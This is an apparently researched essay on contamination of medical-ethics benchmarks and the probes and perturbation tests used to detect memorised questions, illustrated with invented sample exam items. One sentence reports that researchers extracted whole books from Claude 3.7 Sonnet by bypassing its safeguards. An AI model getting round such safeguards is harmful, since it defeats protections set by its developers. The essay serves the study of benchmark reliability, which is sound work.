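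Balepur and colleagues audited 12 general benchmarks but list medicine among the fields they didn't explore, so BenchMarker has no results for MedQA, MedMCQA or any ethics test. The nearest figures are for MMLU, where 45% of questions were online, and its harder revision MMLU-Pro, where 24% were. Questions from real student exams turned up online more often than those written for AI research, and many were on flashcard and tutoring sites. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the others. Exposure may explain part of that gap, but widely circulated questions may also be easier, and on some of the other benchmarks the models scored higher on questions that weren't online. Removing the online questions didn't change the models' ranking.

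Finding a question on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it, because the page may be newer than the model or its owner may block scrapers. Balepur and colleagues report that their web search agreed with human searchers better than a search with infini-gram did. However, the people were checking whether a question was on the web, and a corpus collected years earlier can't contain pages posted since. The comparison therefore can't settle which method better identifies what a model has trained on.

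*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that search the web while answering medical exam questions came across the question and its answer on a page they visited. Tongyi Deep Research, an open system from Alibaba, did so for 24% of the MedMCQA questions used in the study, which had dropped the shorter half of the set, and for 34 of the 1,273 MedQA questions (under 3%).

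That second figure is less reassuring given the results from other systems. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. A third system did so for 9 of the same 100, and a fourth, Valyu, for none. The counting methods differed slightly, but most of the difference probably comes from where each system searches. Valyu seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, it encountered leaked answers 78% of the time. The open-ended half of MedEthicsQA also comes from PubMed papers, so a model that is allowed to search could find the reference answers there without having trained on them.

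Some question banks publish questions themselves. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) built a test from free Medbullets questions by collecting the links that Medbullets had posted on X. *From Small to Large* (2026), which uses the same test, describes the test's questions as public since April 2022.

None of these counts is for ethics questions. But Wei and colleagues collected questions for MedEthicsQA from websites including Medbullets, Quizlet and ProProfs, so sites of this kind do contain ethics questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that developers could filter test-preparation sites out of their training data. It is unclear whether any do, and they might have good reason to keep these sites, which also explain a great deal of medicine.

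### Benchmark files and training splits

Anyone can download the main medical benchmarks. *From Small to Large* took MedQA and MedMCQA from Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, and the download included all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. A developer can exclude that file from training fairly easily, but copies in other people's repositories, with new names and formats, are harder to catch.

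Benchmarks usually come in separate parts, called splits, and developers are supposed to train on one and test on another. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) reports tuning a medical model on one split of MedQA and testing it on another. This is fine as long as the test questions stay out of the training data.

Contamination arises when someone builds an ethics test from a benchmark's training questions. MedMCQA has about 183,000 training questions, according to *Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Classification of Medical Subjects* (2024). The paper's list of subjects includes forensic medicine but not ethics, though some of the forensic medicine questions may concern consent or confidentiality. If ethics questions make up about 1.5% of the total, as they do in the five benchmarks that Wei and colleagues searched, there would be about 2,700 of them. Wei and colleagues don't say how many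 of their multiple-choice questions came from training splits. Any model tuned on one of those splits would already have seen the exact questions taken from it, with their answers.

The limited evidence suggests that this hasn't raised ethics scores by much. Wei and colleagues found that medical models did 4.4% worse than the general models they were built from on ethics questions that could overlap with the training splits, even though they did better on medical knowledge. We would expect higher ethics scores if the tuning had taught them many of the test's answers. Hong and colleagues report that medical tuning can improve ethical competence on PrinciplismQA, but its questions come from textbooks and journal cases, so overlap with the training splits can't explain the improvement. The two teams tested different sets of models, and a general decline could hide a gain from memorised items.

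### Studies that publish their questions

Research on ethics questions can make those questions public. In *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments*, Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2023) used 80 questions on ethics, communication and professionalism, 21 from the free sample tests on the USMLE website and 59 from AMBOSS. According to the paper's data statement, an appendix contains a spreadsheet with all the questions and answers.

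This description suggests that the spreadsheet gives the questions in full. If it does, 59 ethics questions from a paid bank have been free to download since October 2023. The spreadsheet could instead contain shortened versions or reference numbers. But the supplement also shows examples of the prompts, and each prompt consisted of a question's text and its options, so at least a few questions, from either AMBOSS or the official samples, are probably public in full.

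The appendix can't have affected the scores that Brin and colleagues reported, because they tested the models before publishing it. It could affect later studies, such as the Emory University group's, whose 50 AMBOSS questions may include some of the 59 from 2023. It is not known whether GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, the models that group tested, had trained on the appendix. Web scrapers mostly collect the text of pages, and many would skip an attached spreadsheet, but a developer deliberately gathering medical material might well collect it.

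Researchers may also add test questions to training data by entering them into a chatbot, because some providers train later models on conversations, depending on the type of account and its settings. If this happened to the questions that the Emory group pasted into free chatbots, the training data would include the chatbots' answers, which were usually right, but not the answer key.

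## Can a model be made to show that it has memorised a question?

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, but they can question the model. A memorisation probe tests whether a model can reproduce or recognise a specific text that it should know only from training. Unlike a corpus search, a probe can reveal whether a model retained any of a question it trained on. However, a model can also produce the right text by guessing, and ethics questions are often easy to guess.

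All the results below come from general medical questions or other subjects. MedQA is the closest to ethics, but it has too few ethics questions for a separate result.

### Finishing a question from its first half

The simplest probe gives a model the first half of a question and asks it to continue word for word. The tester then compares the continuation with the real second half. One way to compare them is by edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. (Testers often count characters, but words are easier to check by hand.) This gives a similarity score:

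similarity = 1 − (edit distance / number of words in the longer text).

Take the invented question about the woman with the bleeding ulcer. The tester supplies the first three sentences, up to her refusal of blood on religious grounds. The remaining 23 words are:

> Her husband, who does not share her faith, asks the physician to transfuse her once she loses consciousness. What should the physician do?

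Suppose a model reproduces this with "beliefs" for "faith" and "doctor" for the first "physician". That is two edits, so the similarity is 1 − 2/23, or 91%. Such a close match is hard to explain unless the model has seen the question before, since the first half doesn't mention a husband of another faith or a plan to wait until she is unconscious.

A second model writes, "Her husband asks the physician to transfuse her anyway. What should the physician do?" Turning this into the original takes ten edits, so the similarity is 57%. But a model could easily write it without having seen the question, because such stories usually continue with an objecting relative and many ethics questions end with those last five words. If the tester excludes those words from the comparison, the guess's similarity falls to 44%, while the near-copy's stays at 89%.

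A third model writes that the patient's spouse belongs to another religion and wants her to get blood after she passes out. Its answer includes both hard-to-guess details but shares too few words with the original to pass the test. Edit distance is good at finding copies but often misses looser recall, so it is a poor way to check whether a model has seen a source case, especially one the test maker has rewritten. A model may also decline to recite a text it has memorised. Ahmed and colleagues got whole books out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards.

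When GPT-4 appeared, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) probed it for memorised exam content in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. They had bought official practice material from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE, but the probe was still worthwhile because paid questions can also end up online.

They also tested a text-only version of GPT-4 on questions that refer to a picture, and it got roughly 70 to 80% of them right without the picture. In one example, a man has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals, and the question refers to a photograph of his oesophagus. The history points to acid reflux even without the photograph. Because a model can infer missing information in this way, a right answer to an incomplete question is weak evidence that it has seen the complete one.

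*From Small to Large* includes a much larger completion probe in its supplement. Twelve models received the first half of each of 180 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets, once with the name of the dataset and once with only the information that it was a medical exam question. If a model has memorised the dataset, the name should help it complete the questions.

The study scored the completions with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score was 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. A completion counted as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 75 or shared 13 consecutive words with the original. Of the completions with the name, 10 out of 2,160 were nearly verbatim, compared with 4 out of 2,160 without it.

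This is good evidence that these models can't recite many medical exam questions. The comparison between the two prompts is less informative, because a copy on a flashcard site may not mention "MedQA", in which case the name wouldn't help a model recall it. The cut-off of 75 would also be too low for ethics questions. By the usual formula, the second model's guess about the husband scores 70, so a slightly luckier guess would reach the cut-off.

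### Guessing a hidden option

Another probe, TS-Guessing, hides one of the wrong options and has the model fill it in. It uses a wrong option because a model can often work out the right one from medical knowledge, but the question's writer could have chosen many different wrong ones.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* applied this probe to its Medbullets questions, to clinical cases from the journal *JAMA*, and to MedQA. GPT-4 guessed the hidden option for 8.7% of Medbullets, 10.1% of the *JAMA* cases and 5.6% of MedQA. Llama 3 did so for 4.9%, 7.6% and 3.1%. The paper concludes that contamination is low. For comparison, *From Small to Large* cites an earlier result in which GPT-4 recovered the exact hidden option for 57% of MMLU questions.

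These percentages don't measure the share of questions the models had seen, because some options are easier to guess than others. One *JAMA* case offers chromoblastomycosis, hyalohyphomycosis, blastomycosis and phaeohyphomycosis, and a dermatologist who saw three of these fungal infections might well name the fourth. The models also had more clues on the Medbullets questions, which had five options, than on the MedQA questions, which had four.

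The MedQA figure may be too low for a different reason. The four-option version of MedQA was made from a five-option version by dropping one wrong option at random. A model that had memorised all five could supply the dropped one and get no credit.

The same paper also shuffled the options to see whether the models relied on their order. GPT-4's accuracy on Medbullets fell from 60.7% to 59.1%, a difference of five questions out of 308, which could easily be chance. So there is no sign that it had memorised the answer letters.

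### Picking the original from among paraphrases

Recognising a text is usually easier than reciting it, so a recognition test might detect memorisation that a recitation test misses. In the Data Contamination Quiz, one language model creates several versions of a question by rewording parts of it, and the tested model has to pick out the original.

In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) gave models this quiz on questions from Poland's exams for medical specialists. Each model's result is a range. The lower end corrects for lucky guesses, and the upper end is the model's best raw accuracy over several arrangements of the choices. On the text-only questions, the range was 17 to 23% for GPT-5.4-nano, 17 to 27% for a Polish model called LLaVA-Bielik, and 0 to 17% for Gemma 4. On the text of questions with images, LLaVA-Bielik's range reached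 29%.

Pokrywka and colleagues call this contamination negligible. They advise some caution, though, because the quiz normally names the dataset in its prompt, and their dataset is too new for models to know its name.

"Negligible" seems an understatement, since the lower end was between 11 and 17% for four of the five models on the text-only questions. Either these models retained traces of a fair number of questions, or the quiz gives false alarms at about that rate. False alarms are quite plausible, since a model could pick the original just because the paraphrases read awkwardly.

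Running the quiz on questions that a model can't have seen would show which explanation is right. The exams date from 2023 to 2026, so the latest ones might provide such questions for models trained earlier. To save money, the team gave the quiz to only one model from each family, and the highest-scoring model in the study, GPT-5.6, wasn't among them.

### Rebuilding a question from its options

In the main memorisation experiment in *From Small to Large*, each model saw only a question's four options and had to write the question. The prompt included the type of exam the options came from and instructions to keep the question minimal and not invent patient details. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the result matched the original.

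The study tested 14 models from six providers on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets. The models also answered the same questions with and without the answer options. The averages and correlations below cover 12 models. The other two, which the team added to check the effect of model size, rebuilt 18.4% and 21.5% of the questions.

The two strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, rebuilt 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3%. Across the 12 models, the share of questions rebuilt had a correlation of 0.87 with multiple-choice accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. We would expect this if high scores came from memorised questions, but also if stronger models were better at working out what a set of options is about.

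The models did better on the questions they could rebuild than on the others. The gap was 7.4 percentage points when the answer options were included (88.4% correct against 81.0%) and 14.5 points when they were not (62.9% against 48.4%).

Without the answer options, the accuracy gap between rebuilt questions and the rest is about twice as large in percentage points. This doesn't show that memory matters twice as much, because accuracy with the options is already close to its ceiling, which limits the gap. Odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer, have no such ceiling. With the options, the odds were about 7.6 for rebuilt questions and 4.3 for the rest. Without them, they were about 1.7 and 0.94. In both cases the odds were about 1.8 times as high for the rebuilt questions, so the doubling holds only in percentage points, a caveat also given in the supplement.

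Rebuilding a question may have nothing to do with remembering its answer. An easy question may be easier both to answer and to rebuild, even for a model that has never seen it. The supplement therefore compares different models on the same question. If memory helped, the models that could rebuild a question should have answered it correctly more often than the models that couldn't. They did so only slightly more often, and the difference is within the range of chance (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). So the 7.4-point gap seems to come mostly from differences between questions.

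The study also looked at questions that the larger of a provider's two models answered correctly and the smaller one didn't. If larger models did better because they recalled more of the test, they should have been especially good at reconstructing these questions. Instead, they reconstructed them at rates 6.5 points below their own averages, and the shortfall appeared for all six providers. I would not give this result too much weight.

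Questions that a smaller model gets wrong tend to be hard, and a hard question may also be hard to infer from its options. One of the six pairs had only 90 such questions, and the study presents the result as supporting evidence.

To find out how the models rebuilt questions, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 of the accepted reconstructions, ten from each model, in two independent runs. Both runs rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. They rated another 10 as not testing the same thing as the original, so the judge probably should have rejected those. Neither run found a distinctive detail of the original in any of the 120, but the prompt had told the models to leave such details out, which weakens this finding.

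The supplement also describes a negative control, a case where a test should find nothing and any positive result is a false alarm. This control uses newly written questions to test the judge. A model wrote full paraphrases of 120 benchmark questions, along with short restatements and short questions about different facts, and the judge had to identify which ones matched the originals. It accepted 119 of the 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 pairs that the team had deliberately mismatched. The judge therefore seems fairly reliable, but the study doesn't report how often the 14 models can rebuild a question they have never seen.

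Without that number, the 26.8% can't be turned into an estimate of how many questions Qwen 3.7 Plus had memorised. Suppose that a model rebuilds a share m of the questions it has memorised and a share u of those it hasn't. If it rebuilds a share r overall, then the share it has memorised is

c = (r − u) / (m − u).

Suppose Qwen 3.7 Plus can rebuild every question it has memorised (m = 100%). If it can rebuild none of the others (u = 0), it had memorised 26.8% of the questions. If it can rebuild 20% of the others, the estimate falls to 8.5%, and if it can rebuild 26.8% of them, the estimate falls to zero. The inspection suggests that u is a large part of r, the share of all questions rebuilt, since 107 of the 120 rebuilt questions needed no memory.

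### Tests that use the model's probabilities

The probes described so far need only a model's written output. Likelihood-based tests use the probability the model assigns to each token of a text, so they might detect memorisation that is too weak for the model to reproduce the text. Their main drawback is that providers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities.

One such test, Min-K%++, focuses on the tokens a model predicts least well. In the transfusion question, these might be the patient's age and the ulcer. The test scores each token by comparing its probability with those of the model's other predictions at that point, then averages the lowest scores, such as the lowest fifth. If even this average is high, the model may have trained on the text.

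Another test uses the order of the questions in a published file. A model that trained on the file may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a random one. The tester shuffles the questions thousands of times and counts how often a shuffled order is at least as probable as the published one. This can detect exposure to a benchmark file, but it misses questions that a scraper collected one at a time from study sites.

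A third test, CoDeC, checks whether a model benefits from seeing another question from the same test first. Let L(x) be the average log-probability per token of question x, and let L(x | e) be the same average when another question, e, comes before it. Then

Δ(x) = L(x | e) − L(x), and

contamination score = (number of questions with Δ(x) below 0) / (number of questions).

If the test is new to the model, the extra question shows it the format and vocabulary, so Δ is usually positive. If the model has already trained on the test, the extra question adds little and may lower L. For example, if L for the transfusion question rises from −2.3 to −2.0 when another question comes first, Δ is +0.3 and the question doesn't count towards the score. For a memorised question, L might fall from −0.4 to −0.5, which does count. The score is the share of questions with a negative Δ. A score above 0.8 indicates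 contamination, a score below 0.6 indicates none, and anything between them is inconclusive. A test of 200 questions with 130 negative values would score 0.65, which is inconclusive.

### How often the detectors are right

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two other detectors on models whose training data is at least partly known. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. On texts from the Pile, CoDeC was right half the time, because it flagged every set as contaminated and the models had trained on only half of them.

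The other two detectors are forms of dataset inference. This method combines several likelihood scores to check whether a suspect set of texts scores as more familiar than a set the model wasn't trained on. In the original form, the tester has to supply the second set, which must resemble the suspect set in every other way. Otherwise, the method can't distinguish texts the model was trained on from texts that are just easier to predict.

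This condition often fails in practice. The original form of the method wrongly identified three OLMo 2 models as having trained on the training questions of MMLU and of a reading test called DROP. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers describe its training data, and they hadn't used those questions. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty or style, a difference known as distribution shift.

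The newer form needs no existing unseen set because it trains a small model to write one, but this takes a lot of text. With only 2,000 documents, about the size of a typical benchmark, the imitations were poor. For one collection of web pages, a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.88 at telling real passages from imitations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the small model was trained on nearly the full collection, that score fell to 0.55. Across all the collections, correct results rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32.

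The most relevant results come from tests of whether seven medical models had been trained on the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA. The original form of dataset inference detected training on MedMCQA in four models and on MedQA in none, with no false alarms on the test questions. It missed 10 of 14 cases even though the models had been trained on the exact questions and answers. A negative result from this method on ethics questions would therefore be very weak evidence that a model had not been trained on them.

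Ethics tests also tend to be small. The team's setup used 250 texts from each side to combine the scores and at least 1,000 more for the final comparison. The Emory University study is far too small for that. PrinciplismQA and MedEthicsQA are large enough, but the tester would still need an equally large unseen set of the same kind. Newly written questions could easily differ in subject, with more about telehealth and fewer about paper records, and the tester might then mistake the change of subject for contamination.

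*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* shows what can go wrong without a negative control. The study tested models that answer questions about medical images and used BLIP-2, a general image model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions, as its control.

One of its detectors compares a model's Min-K%++ score on each question with the median score of the other models. On SLAKE, a test that includes many chest X-rays and other scans, it flagged two models because about 24% of the questions looked unusually easy for them, above the 5% threshold. It also flagged the control, BLIP-2, for which the figure was almost 20%.

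Another detector compares the 25 questions that each model finds easiest. The same two models had identical lists on SLAKE. In an earlier draft, the researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models shared training data, but they withdrew that interpretation when BLIP-2 showed the same pattern.

The order test worked better. On a public copy of another image benchmark, OmniMedVQA, it flagged all five of the medical and general models but not BLIP-2, a control model. On PathVQA, a pathology test, it flagged one model (p = 0.002), but it also flagged BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016), probably because the published file groups questions by source slide. It did not flag a second control model, InstructBLIP, on PathVQA (p = 1.0). If the team had used only InstructBLIP as a control, it might well have reported contamination, so one control may not be enough. Grouping ethics questions by topic in a published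 file could cause the same problem.

### What is harder with ethics questions

The answer options in an ethics question often reveal the scenario, and they usually reveal more about the patient than a list of four diseases would. The four options in the transfusion question mention a transfusion, the patient's refusal, her husband's consent and the moment when she loses consciousness. From these alone, a capable model could write, "A woman refuses a blood transfusion, and her husband asks the physician to give it once she is unconscious. What should the physician do?" A judge would probably accept this as a match, so a model could pass the probe without ever having seen the question, which is invented.

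Other ethics questions have the opposite problem, because options such as "consult the ethics committee", "speak to the family" and "refer the patient to a colleague" fit hundreds of different stories. A model that had memorised one of these questions could still reasonably write a different option, and the probe would not detect the memorisation.

Hidden options are easy to guess for a similar reason. If the tester hides option B in the transfusion question, anyone who has read a few questions about refused treatment might suggest going to court. If the tester accepts only the exact wording, "Ask a court to order the transfusion", a model that remembers the option loosely will fail, but if any mention of a court is enough, a model that has never seen the question could pass.

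Stock phrases also make the paraphrase quiz less reliable. Many exam questions ask for "the most appropriate next step". If a paraphrase changes this to "the best thing to do now", a model can pick out the original just from its typical exam wording. Likelihood-based tests have the same problem, because a familiar story in familiar wording will have a high probability whether or not that version was in the model's training data.

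A close match is better evidence when it includes details that nobody could work out. For instance, a tester could remove the names Dr. Avery and Scott Daley from PrinciplismQA's sample case and ask the model to supply them. A model that produced "Scott Daley" would almost certainly have trained on the case or a copy of it. The tester could do the same with newly invented cases to measure how often the model guesses names correctly by luck.

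It is much harder to test whether a model has memorised the commentary's advice. If a model tells the widower's physician to ask the daughter what she is afraid of, it may have learned this from the commentary, but a thoughtful adviser who had never read it could say the same.

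## What happens when a familiar question is reworded or its facts are changed?

A tester can also check for memorisation by changing questions and seeing whether the model still answers them correctly. If the model had only memorised the original answers, its score should fall. But scores fall for other reasons too, and these depend on whether the tester changed the wording, the facts or the answer format. Most of the direct evidence on medical ethics comes from one small study of altered cases. The indirect evidence concerns everyday moral disputes and general medical questions.

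### One case changed in three ways

In this invented question, a mother refuses a transfusion for her child.

> A nine-year-old girl arrives at the hospital with a torn spleen and is losing blood fast. She will die within the hour without a transfusion. Her mother, the only parent present, refuses blood on religious grounds. What should the physician do?
>
> A. Respect the mother's refusal and give every other treatment
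>
> B. Transfuse the girl at once despite the refusal
>
> C. Ask a court to authorise the transfusion
>
> D. Let the girl decide

The key is B, because the mother can't veto life-saving treatment and a court order could come too late.

A reworded question keeps the facts and the correct answer. It might begin, "A mother has brought in her daughter, who is nine and bleeding heavily from an injured spleen. The mother's faith forbids transfusions and she won't agree to one, although the girl can't survive the next hour without it." A model that knows the rule should still choose B. If its score falls across many reworded questions, its answers depended partly on the original phrasing, either because it had memorised the text or because it is sensitive to phrasing in general. A steady score doesn't rule out contamination, since a model that has learned to link a nine-year-old, a torn spleen and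 a religious mother with "transfuse" will get both versions right.

In an altered-fact item, the girl has stopped bleeding and will recover without a transfusion, though more slowly. The correct answer is now A, because parents have much more say over treatment that a child can do without. A model that still chooses B is probably answering the familiar question instead of this one.

The wrong answers a model chooses are more informative here than the drop in its score. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 altered questions wrong. If it picked at random among the three wrong options, about 10 of those answers would match the original answer key. If 27 match, the model is following the familiar version. Even then, it may never have seen the test question. Textbooks often describe parents who refuse a blood transfusion their child needs, and a model could have learned the usual answer from general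 ethics text.

In an altered-format item, the girl is again bleeding to death, but the tester replaces option B, immediate transfusion, with "None of the other answers". This makes the task harder because the model must now reject A, C and D outright, rather than just recognise that B is better than them. A model that correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently, will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), even if it has memorised nothing. The new answer key is also open to dispute, because an ethicist could reasonably defend phoning a judge once immediate transfusion is no longer an option.

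### New wording

The closest evidence on reworded ethics questions comes from everyday disputes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model edited the posts, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) decided who was at fault.

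Small edits to the posts, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the models' verdicts. The models also contradicted themselves on 4 to 13% of the posts when they judged the same text again, so the edits may have had almost no effect of their own. Any test of reworded questions needs this baseline to distinguish the effect of the new wording from ordinary variation between runs.

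When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold forum posts about disputes from a different point of view, 24.3% of the models' verdicts flipped. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, since they chose posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with the models' training data. So a model can be quite sensitive to how someone tells a story it has probably never seen. The figure would probably be lower for licensing-exam questions, because the forum disputes have no answer key, the models chose among five verdicts, and the flips were concentrated in the morally ambiguous cases.

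In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on general medical questions from four sets, including MedQA and Medbullets. They altered only questions the models had already answered correctly, then measured how often each model stayed correct. Most large models were highly consistent when the syntax changed but the meaning and surrounding context did not, while the small models were less consistent.

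Unexpectedly, the small models performed much better with new syntax than with changed answer options. Wen and colleagues conclude that these models had the medical knowledge but relied on a memorised shortcut when a question appeared in its usual form. On this account, new syntax disrupts the shortcut, so the model uses its medical knowledge instead.

A preference for certain answer letters could also produce much the same pattern. If a small model tends to choose B, it will get more questions right when B is the key and lose some of them when the tester shuffles the options, even if it has never seen the questions before. The test included only questions the models had got right, which would favor questions whose key happened to match the preferred letter. Wen and colleagues took the majority answer from five runs, which reduces the effect of chance but not of a steady preference for a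 letter.

### Changed facts

Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang tested commercial models on lateral-thinking puzzles and slightly changed versions of well-known medical-ethics cases. They published the study, *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. A press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the team work, describes two of the test items.

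One was the surgeon's dilemma, a riddle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is his mother, which many people miss because they assume a surgeon is a man. The team changed the riddle to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

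The other item is closer to clinical ethics. In the familiar version, religious parents refuse a life-saving transfusion for their child. The team changed the case and stated that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

*Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025), a Mind Matters commentary that quotes the article, reports that the team ran each question ten times on seven models. Neither the commentary nor the press release gives error rates, only words like "some" and "many." The ten runs show how reliably a model handles one altered transfusion case, but they can't replace a larger set of cases, because a model that fails all ten might handle a different case well.

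These mistakes are hard to explain without some kind of recall, because nothing in the altered text suggests a refusal. But they are weak evidence of test contamination, because the surgeon riddle has circulated for fifty years and models have presumably trained on many retellings of it and of the transfusion case. A model could easily learn the standard answer from those retellings without ever seeing a benchmark.

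A model might also be treating the altered fact as the user's mistake. Mind Matters points out that there is no puzzle left once the father is the surgeon, and no obvious dilemma once the parents agree. A person who heard this version of the riddle might well assume the teller had got it wrong. A better altered case would still leave a real question to answer, as the invented case does when the girl no longer needs blood.

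The transfusion error would also be easy to miss in a multiple-choice test. The child should get blood whether the parents refuse or consent, so a model that had overlooked the consent could still choose the correct answer, "transfuse". The mistake shows only when the model explains its answer or when the options distinguish treating with consent from treating without it.

A further problem with famous dilemmas is that philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues gave fourteen models five medical versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save several. All of the models sometimes favoured the utilitarian choice, and some were inconsistent. These answers can't show that a model relied on recall unless the tester also knows how it answers the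 original trolley problem.

Altered diagnostic cases give a better idea of how the errors happen. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution where it no longer fits. Its error analysis examined how DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B handled the evidence that should have changed their diagnoses. Sometimes a model never mentioned the evidence. In other cases it mentioned the evidence but chose the most likely diagnosis without checking whether the two were compatible. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented mechanisms to reconcile the evidence with the wrong diagnosis.

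In the transfusion case, a model making that last error would note the parents' consent, decide without any grounds that someone had pressured them, and then discuss how to override them. An answer that never mentions consent is different because it could be simple carelessness. However, *MedEinst* is about diagnosis, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the altered ethics cases with 2026 models. Current models may no longer make the same mistakes, particularly on cases that the press has written about.

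### Changed answer formats

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known test of this kind in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new answer was correct for 68 of them. One of these was about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The original answer was "Reassurance", because the condition usually resolves without treatment.

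Six models answered the 68 questions in both forms, with instructions to reason step by step. Three of the models have different version numbers in the paper's text and its table. The names below follow the text, which agrees with *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025), an article published after Dolan interviewed Bedi.

| Model | Original questions correct | Altered questions correct | Fall in percentage points |
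|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60 of 68 (88.2%) | 42 of 68 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 40 of 68 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 of 68 (85.3%) | 33 of 68 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on the original and altered questions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. This claim is too strong, since the altered questions also require the model to confidently reject every remaining option. No physicians took the altered test, so nobody knows how far a competent person's score would fall.

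The results across models also fit a difference in skill better than a difference in exposure to the questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the same number of original questions right, but Claude lost 23 of its correct answers overall and R1 lost only six. Training in reasoning explains this more simply than Claude having memorised far more of MedQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models whose scores fell least, were the two that developers had trained specifically to reason at length, which should help with eliminating options one by one. All six models are now old, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the study left out the newest reasoning models of its time, which it said might do better.

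Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in their altered questions. Every model they tested often chose a wrong option when there was no correct one, even if the list included "None of the above". When the models learned only from the instructions that there might be no correct answer, most stayed correct less than 40% of the time.

In a much larger study, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) collected more than 38,000 questions from Polish licensing and specialist exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. They changed the format of about two thirds of the questions. In some, "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right answer. In others, the model had to list every correct statement or option instead of choosing from ready-made combinations such as "C and D are correct".

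The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 points on the Polish ones. Most of the others started with lower scores and fell further. The questions covered general medicine, with no separate result for ethics. The averages include only changes of format, so they don't measure how a model would perform with new wording or changed facts.

Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring, because a model got credit on the list questions only if its whole list was right. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 59% of the time. In the original format, a model that misjudged one statement could still choose the correct answer if its own combination wasn't among the options and the closest option was the right one.

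Lasik and colleagues also removed the options from questions that made sense without them, and used another language model to grade the answers. Qwen3.5-122B got 63% of these questions right. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, got 43% right, compared with only 14% on the other altered formats. The 43% and 14% come from different questions, and the grader agreed only moderately well with medical experts (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, a gap that large suggests that the list and "none" formats substantially understate what a model can answer. A model could recall a memorised answer without seeing any options, so the result doesn't show where the answers came from.

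### How much of a fall comes from memorisation?

The Polish team also checked six models for contamination, using the paraphrase quiz described earlier. The six included Qwen3.5-35B but not its larger relative, Qwen3.5-122B. Estimated contamination for Qwen3.5-35B was between 5.5% and 10.5% across three editions of the exams for medical and dental graduates.

Qwen3.5-35B nonetheless fell by 38 points in English and 33 in Polish. If the quiz is roughly right, memorised questions can't account for most of the drop. Even if the model had memorised 10.5% of the questions and got them all wrong after the change, its score would have fallen by only 10.5 points. The quiz could have missed some memorised questions, it tested exposure to the questions but not to the answer key, and it covered only some of the exams behind the average. But its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three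 or more for memorisation to explain the whole drop.

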